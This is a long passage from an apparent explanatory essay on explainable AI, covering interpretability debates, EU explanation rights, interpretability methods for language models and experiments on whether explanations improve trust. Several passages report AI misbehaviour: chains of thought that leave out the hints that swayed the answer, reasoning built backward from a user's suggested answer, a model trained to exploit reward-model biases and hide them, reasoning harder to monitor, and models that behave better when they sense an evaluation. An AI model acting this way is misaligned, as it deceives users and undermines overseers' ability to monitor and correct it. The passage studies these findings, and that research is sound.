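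Rudin's case is weaker for images, where the inputs are pixels. Her group built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, and their accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. People can see which parts the network matched, but the layers that calculate the similarity remain opaque.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demanding explanations holds AI to a standard that medicine itself does not meet. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and have used lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods without being sure why it works. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs because studies have shown that they help. Medical theories are often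 incomplete or mistaken, so London thought it more important to verify that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task, and to restrict it to that task.

The history of medicine gives him plenty of support. In the 1980s, doctors had an excellent explanation of why drugs that suppress extra heartbeats should save heart attack survivors. But in a randomised trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

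But most networks have not met the standard of testing that the comparison with drugs implies. A trial shows what happens to patients who get a treatment, while a held-out test only compares a model's answers with old records. The pneumonia models did well on old records, but patients with asthma might have died in a trial that sent them home based on the models' predictions. A network's accuracy, unlike a drug's effect, may also depend on which scans a clinic usually orders. London's argument therefore justifies using an opaque model if people have tested it as they would test a drug and continue to monitor it, but not if they have only a good test score.

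Even a proper trial can miss a fault that affects few people. If one patient in 20 had asthma, a trial of 1,000 would include about 50 asthmatics, half of whom would get the model's advice. A few extra deaths among those 25 people could easily be mistaken for chance. With a readable model, a doctor could notice the asthma graph before the trial began.

Rudin and London disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. London's argument gives no reason to choose an opaque model over an equally accurate readable one, and Rudin's rule does not forbid an opaque model that a trial has confirmed is much better. They still disagree about how often such a case arises, and how much accuracy people should give up for a model whose faults they can see.

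### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and that a computer makes alone, such as refusing credit. Where the law allows these decisions because of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties, so legal scholars disagreed about whether the right existed.

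The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this in two cases about credit scores. In 2023, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or other company draws strongly on it. In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment told her little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

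The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The firm had to show any claimed trade secrets to the authority or court, which would decide what she could see.

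These requirements are hard to meet together when a network is opaque. The full calculation would be a faithful explanation, as the words "actually applied" require, but people could not understand it. A short list of LIME weights would be intelligible but only approximate. Telling people how different data would have changed the result is accurate and easy to understand, but it can leave out the reason, for example when either of two faults would have been enough to refuse an applicant.

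The GDPR's rules cover only decisions that are essentially automatic. Article 86 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not require an explanation of how the model works internally, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

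It was unclear whether anyone could use Article 86 in late 2026. Its starting date was 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Act began to apply generally that day. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, but the postponed rules include the section that classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. A bank could argue that no system would count as high-risk until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

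The delay also affects the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists as subject to a grace period. Without this notice, many people would not know to ask for an explanation. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if the design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that kept an opaque scoring model from 2025 unchanged might therefore never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one.

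## Since 2020: language models that give reasons for their answers

A lender that has to explain why it refused a loan could now have a language model write the letter. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the string and runs the network again. These models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including many explanations, so they can reply fluently when someone asks why they gave an answer.

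When a user typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rules it had used. A language model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, by predicting what comes next. The explanation may justify the answer well and still be wrong about how the network reached it.

Many models also write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are more likely to be faithful than a reason given afterwards, because the network takes its own earlier text as input, so the steps can affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains short or adding mistakes to them and checking whether Claude models changed their answers. The answers depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others, and a reader who sees only the chain can't tell how much it affected the answer.

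Lyu and colleagues removed part of the doubt by having a model turn each question into a program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. The program accurately shows how the answer was calculated, but it doesn't explain why the network wrote that program. The method also works only for questions that a program can express.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an unusually clear case of an unfaithful explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to correctly add 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths.

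One path estimated the size of the sum. It detected that one number was near 36 and the other near 60, and activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path handled only the last digits. It detected a 6 and a 9 and activated a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person recalls that 6 and 9 make 15. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

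The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

The reply is an excellent justification of the answer, since anyone who follows the schoolbook method will get 95, but it misdescribes how the model got there. This matters to someone deciding when to rely on the model. If the model used only the two paths, the rough estimate would have to fall between 90 and 100 for the answer to come out right, so the model would make mistakes when the estimate was poor, whether or not the sum involved a carry. Someone who believed the model's account would check the sums with a carry and trust the rest.

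The reply would also mislead anyone who wanted to find out what the network had learned. It gave the schoolbook method, which people had described in the training text, and left out the method that training had produced, which combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to do them through backpropagation, which favours whatever weights give the right next token. Nothing in training tied the explanation to the calculation, so there is no need to suppose the model was hiding anything.

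Evidence for the last-digit path also comes from outside this sum. The feature for a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

### Hints that go unmentioned

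Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues used this design in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer, so a long chain was not a sign that the model had disclosed it. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

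Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The share of these changed answers with the hint acknowledged in the chain of thought ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The low rates of 2025 are therefore not a fixed property of such models. But even the best model failed to acknowledge the hint for about one in ten of the answers it changed, and a user would not know which ones.

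The chains' acknowledgment rate also depended on the kind of hint. Across the 12 models, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. Its acknowledgment rate was 94.6% for harmful hints and less than 2% for helpful ones, a gap that a high overall rate could hide.

These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Young also searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and omit most details. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will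 usually not learn about the hint.

The experiments show that chains omit an influence, but they don't show that everything else in the chains is false. An incomplete chain may still help someone watching for misconduct. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that a chain used this way doesn't have to match the computation exactly, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour people are worried about. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a test, a supervisor can act on that without knowing anything else about how the model works.

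This more modest use of written reasoning has become less reliable. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's own tests had found the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, substantially harder for people to monitor than that of earlier models. However, OpenAI noted that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

Astra also uses a looped design, in which activations can pass through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might take the technique further, until a model's reasoning no longer appeared in its text at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for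 keeping chains of thought readable.

### Reading concepts from activations

Researchers who cannot rely on a model's written reasons can try to read its activations. Gorman and Sejnowski did this for three hidden units in their sonar network, but a language model has far more units, and a typical one responds to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it cannot give each concept its own unit.

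A network can instead give each concept a direction. The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Two units, for example, have room for three directions 120° apart. An arrow of length 1 along one of them scores 1 on that direction and −0.5 on the other two, so a program can tell which concept is present, provided that only one is. Reading either unit on its own would mix the three concepts together. Thousands of units have room for a great many directions, as long as few are in use at once.

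Lindsey and colleagues looked for such directions in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second model to reproduce many of Haiku's internal activations using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They named each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. This resembles how researchers analyzed hidden units in the 1980s, and the names could be just as mistaken. Unlike those researchers, they then changed the features inside the original model to see whether it behaved as they expected from the names.

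For instance, the model correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features suggested that it had first represented Texas and then the capital of Texas, and that it had also used a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, the swap should not have produced the capital of another state.

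They used the same approach to compare chains of thought. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its chain was faithful, because the features showed it computing the square root of 64. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. Its written chain went from the cosine to the answer, but the features showed it working backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. (In radians it is about 0.76.) When the researchers varied the user's answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one.

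A medical example comes closest to what MYCIN's builders wanted. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and had the model choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the description never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely choice became decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. A physician who asked why the model had asked about vision could therefore get an answer that researchers had tested.

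The result was less clear for a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain, and its written rationale was to rule out an acute heart condition. But the features for that condition received only weak input from the symptoms in the description, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared that condition with heart failure. The two written rationales would have looked equally sound to a physician.

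Changing a feature doesn't always have the effect its name suggests. The researchers studied a trick that got the model to start explaining how to make a bomb. Strengthening some early features that respond to the word "bomb" raised the chance of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%, no matter how much they were strengthened. Similarly, features for unfamiliar names seemed in one case to help the model decline a question about someone it had no information on, but activating them did not make it decline a question about Michael Jordan.

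### Words a model is ready to write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described another way to find directions, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens starts from the words a model could write and works back to the activations that would make it more likely to write them. It is named after the table of derivatives it uses.

If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, changing one of its numbers slightly will change the activations at the last layer, *h*_final, and so the scores of the possible next tokens. Backpropagation uses the same calculus to measure how a weight affects the error. In a single text, however, the derivative mixes the model's general readiness to write a word with whatever it is doing in that text. The researchers therefore averaged over 1,000 texts, and over the current and all later positions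 in each:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then apply this average to the activations they want to read:

token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here norm rescales the list, W is the model's table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later.

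When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word appeared in the request or the reply. In other tests, the top-ranked words identified a bug in a piece of code and the function of a protein given as a raw sequence.

Researchers can also use the lens to change the model's activations. Each token has its own direction, so they can measure how strongly the activations point along two of these directions, swap the two amounts, and leave everything else unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed these directions more widely. The model could still write fluently and interpret its input, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning.

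In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on what it would write if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its ethical principles. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and suppressing the directions that this training had added largely reversed the improvement. This is some of the best evidence that what a model can put into words is related to what guides its behaviour. But the researchers also found that most of the model's features lie outside these directions, which would fit an account like the one about carrying the 1, where the model's explanation did not match its calculation.

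The paper's title refers to a theory of conscious access in people, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models experience anything. The method does not require access to Claude; Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### How much these readings cover

Nobody has a single figure for the share of a model's behaviour that such methods explain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They saw the model choose a rhyming word before starting a line of verse in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or their features had missed it.

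Some of the gaps come from the method's design. A language model's attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Lindsey and colleagues took the pattern of movement as given and traced only what followed from it. They could therefore show how the model worked backwards from the user's answer of 4, but not why it used that answer, which a person relying on the model would most want to know.

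Labour is another limit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the traced steps, even for a prompt of tens of words. Modern chains of thought run to thousands of words. The Jacobian lens produces a list of words much more quickly, but it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A word such as "done" also gives much less detail than a rule.

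### The trust claim restated

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the trust claim for language models in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and he thought they were right to be. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Reece, 2025). He wanted something like an MRI scanner for models, precise enough to reveal their inner workings in full.

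Towell and Shavlik had worried that a network might be unreliable on real-world problems. Amodei added the worry that training could produce a system that deceives people or seeks power without anyone having designed it to, and that the same process would make such tendencies hard to detect.

A sceptic can reply, using London's comparison with drugs such as aspirin, that people already use things whose workings nobody understands, and that testing can justify this. The hint experiments support this reply, because researchers discovered without examining any activations that models leave out the causes of their answers when explaining them.

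But a test is informative only if the system behaves the same way in use as it does under test. Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model may respond to being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found that models sometimes represented words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations, and that suppressing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the evaluation had not shown.

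This is a good reason to want Amodei's scanner, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built one. In the most encouraging trial so far, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers, and not to disclose this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, and in only one of 100 similar texts that were not laid out as conversations. One of the biases favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

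The researchers knew about the hidden goal before they looked for it. They warn that if nobody knew a model's faults, their method would be quite likely to miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

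## Do explanations raise trust? Experiments from 1995 to 2026

Even a faithful explanation helps only if its reader uses the system better afterwards. Since the 1990s, researchers have gone beyond surveys like Teach and Shortliffe's by giving people a computer's advice with and without explanations and comparing the results.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

These experiments measure three outcomes. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system. Reliance is how much they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not completely determine it. For example, a doctor may follow a program she distrusts when she is tired, or overrule one she trusts when she is confident in her own judgment.

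When the advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If someone values a flat at $1.0 million, learns that a model values it at $1.4 million, and settles on $1.1 million, the weight given to the model's estimate is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if they ignored the model and 1 if they copied it.

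Reliance can rise while appropriate reliance falls. Suppose the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person follows right advice with probability *f* and wrong advice with probability *g*. Then

appropriate reliance = a·f + (1 − a)(1 − g)

In this invented example, the advice is right 80% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 85% | 90% |
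| Follows wrong advice | 40% | 70% |
| Follows advice overall | 76% | 86% |
| Relies appropriately | 80% | 78% |

The explanations made the person more willing to follow the advice but worse at deciding when to follow it. This is plausible because people already follow most correct advice, so there is more room for them to start following wrong advice.

The score for appropriate reliance can also rise when people get no better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an explanation raised *f*, the rate at which people follow right advice, and *g*, the rate at which they follow wrong advice, by the same amount. The score would still go up whenever the advice was right more than half the time. To find out whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, researchers have to report the two rates separately.

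The arguments made in the 1990s require different kinds of evidence. The claim that opacity limited the use of networks requires evidence that explanations increase stated trust and reliance. Towell and Shavlik worried that a network might be unreliable on real-world problems, and Craven hoped that people could validate a model by reading it. Their arguments require evidence that explanations lead to appropriate reliance.

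### Auditors and camouflaged soldiers

Ye and Johnson (1995) noted that there was little evidence at the time that explanations influenced users' confidence. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, they had twenty practising auditors evaluate an expert system's conclusions in a laboratory. They compared three kinds of explanation: a trace of the program's steps, a justification for its reasoning, and an account of its overall strategy.

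Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that users want the reasons behind the rules as well as the rules a program applied. But users who accept advice more readily may not be relying on it appropriately. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. In those fields, a persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed the error.

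Telling people why a system might make mistakes can also increase their trust in it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

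Relying more on the aid was not clearly better in this task. In an earlier study, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 such slides, some of them with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. However reliable the aid was, the students over-relied on it more often than they under-relied on it (27% versus 13%).

### Wolves in the snow

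Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that highlights the parts of a case that most affect a model's answer. In the same paper, they tested whether explanations could make people trust a bad model less. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs. They had chosen photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

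The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw the classifier's answers for ten photographs. It classified eight correctly but got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

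| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Here the explanations succeeded by lowering stated trust. The study was small, and it had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fault was also easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted it, because snow is obviously not part of a wolf. But the students were deciding whether to trust the whole model, as someone choosing a network for a hospital must. Most later experiments asked people to accept or reject one answer at a time.

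### Clear and opaque models of house prices

A completely faithful explanation can still make mistakes harder to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which some 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the first, 1,250 participants saw one of four displays or, for comparison, had no model. The model used either two or eight features of each flat, and it was either clear, showing the weight it gave each feature, or a black box. Its predictions were almost always the same across the four displays, which therefore differed mainly in presentation.

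Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the flat's price themselves. Those with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the eight-feature black box (0.25 points more on a five-point scale). But on ordinary flats they followed their model no more closely than the black-box group did, although they would have done better to copy it.

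The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this number corrected the prediction less than people with a black box did, even though seeing it should have made the mistake easier to spot. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average and got much the same result, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

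Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers distracted people from the unusual flat. Participants with the clear eight-feature model, who had the most to read, were the worst at guessing its predictions and made the largest errors in their own price estimates. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with clear models then corrected the models' mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also read a note that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of a clear model almost disappeared.

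The results do not mean that people should prefer opaque models. The participants were not property experts, and the note helped by showing them where to look. But a doctor reading the pneumonia graphs would also need to know which patients were unusual, and the graphs alone might not show this.

### Teams of people and AI

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions with AI explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will look like a benefit. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people given the AI's advice with explanations 74.6%. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but they would have done better still by always copying it.

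Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and kept about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a short written argument for the logic questions and usually LIME's highlighting of influential words for the reviews. Participants could earn bonuses for accuracy, but not the largest ones if they always agreed with the AI.

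On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they reached 89%. When they also saw an explanation, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, the AI's advice also helped, but explaining it did not significantly add to the benefit.

Despite this lack of change overall, explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people agreed with it more often in both cases. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that participants learned to rely on it less.

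They also tried to discourage blind agreement by explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. But doubting a wrong answer helps only if the person can find the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Pooling the studies

Two recent meta-analyses suggest that explanations have small average effects on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the result mainly concerns the trust people report. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because people who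 like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments and measured how often people made the right decision. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary between people.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
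| AI advice with explanations, against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the second effect isolates the explanations, because the first also includes the benefit of the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52 or 53 times in 100.

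Even this may overstate the effect. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example from unclear procedures for assigning people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk experiments but 0.05 in low-risk ones, which is not significantly different from zero. Missing information about methods was part of the problem. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues had already urged researchers to report their participants, procedures, measures and control conditions more fully in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for DARPA's programme.

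After Haag removed five unusual results, the remaining studies differed little more than chance would produce, and the average was still only 0.10. Those studies would have differed more if large benefits and harms were cancelling out, so these experiments give little sign of a large hidden benefit, although real work may differ from the tasks they used.

### Clinicians

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured all three outcomes in the same experiment. Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated fetal age from ultrasound images in three stages of 65 images each, first without AI, then with a neural network's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of the network's training images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks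 like one she has seen at 30 weeks.

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the network's advice when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's own judgment, or did not rely on it when it was further from the truth.

| | No AI | Network's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
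| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Estimates that agreed with the network's | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Of the changes between the last two columns, only the rise in confidence was statistically significant. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not clearly improve their estimates or increase their trust in the network.

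Individual results also varied widely around the averages. One clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians' estimates got worse. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including the clinicians' experience, predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest average benefit or a useful predictor. The task was also unfamiliar, because the clinicians normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements.

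Reviews of other clinical studies report more favourable results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses. But many of those studies compared diagnoses before and after clinicians had help from an AI, so much of the improvement may have come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. In the ultrasound experiment, the network's estimates reduced the average error by 7.8 days, and adding explanations reduced it by only another 1.4 days.

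Some better evidence favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which reviewed 57 studies, describes an experiment that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review counted 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of those also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

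Clinicians still ask for explanations, as they did in 1980. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, clinicians said they needed to know why a program had flagged a patient as high risk before deciding whether to act. Their request is reasonable, since they may have to justify the decision to the patient, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would improve the decision.

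### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent arguments for a prediction, and people seem to follow such arguments whether or not they should. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about 320 participants made predictions from census or student records with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a language model's explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

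The kind of explanation had a small but significant effect on how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 3% of the variation (a partial eta squared of 0.03). People followed it more often with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than with the prediction alone. Extreme persuasion seemed to work less well, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. People's accuracy did not change significantly in any condition.

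In a smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants also became more confident but not more accurate after seeing an explanation. They answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time at first, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have scored higher by copying its answers.

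Trust can work against appropriate reliance, partly because people who trust a system check it less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker that gave a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more tended to follow its verdicts more often, use its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and use the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These modest correlations don't show that the explanations stopped anyone from checking. But if a fluent explanation increases someone's trust, it may also make them less likely to open the evidence that would reveal a mistake.

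*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from no effect to 33%. The share of correct decisions rose by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. When the researchers analysed right and wrong advice separately, they found no measurable loss in people's ability to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The evidence is borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.025 appears to count only improvements, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Still, the result counts against the idea that written explanations always lead people to accept more mistakes.

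*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The aim is to keep users from ignoring good advice without making them too trusting. Low trust is sometimes justified, so this can work only if the program can detect when users trust it too little.

### Whether the explanations were bad ones

Supporters of explanation can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations. LIME's highlighting only approximates what a model does, and a few coloured words may not tell a reader much. If so, the results would be a reason to develop better explanations.

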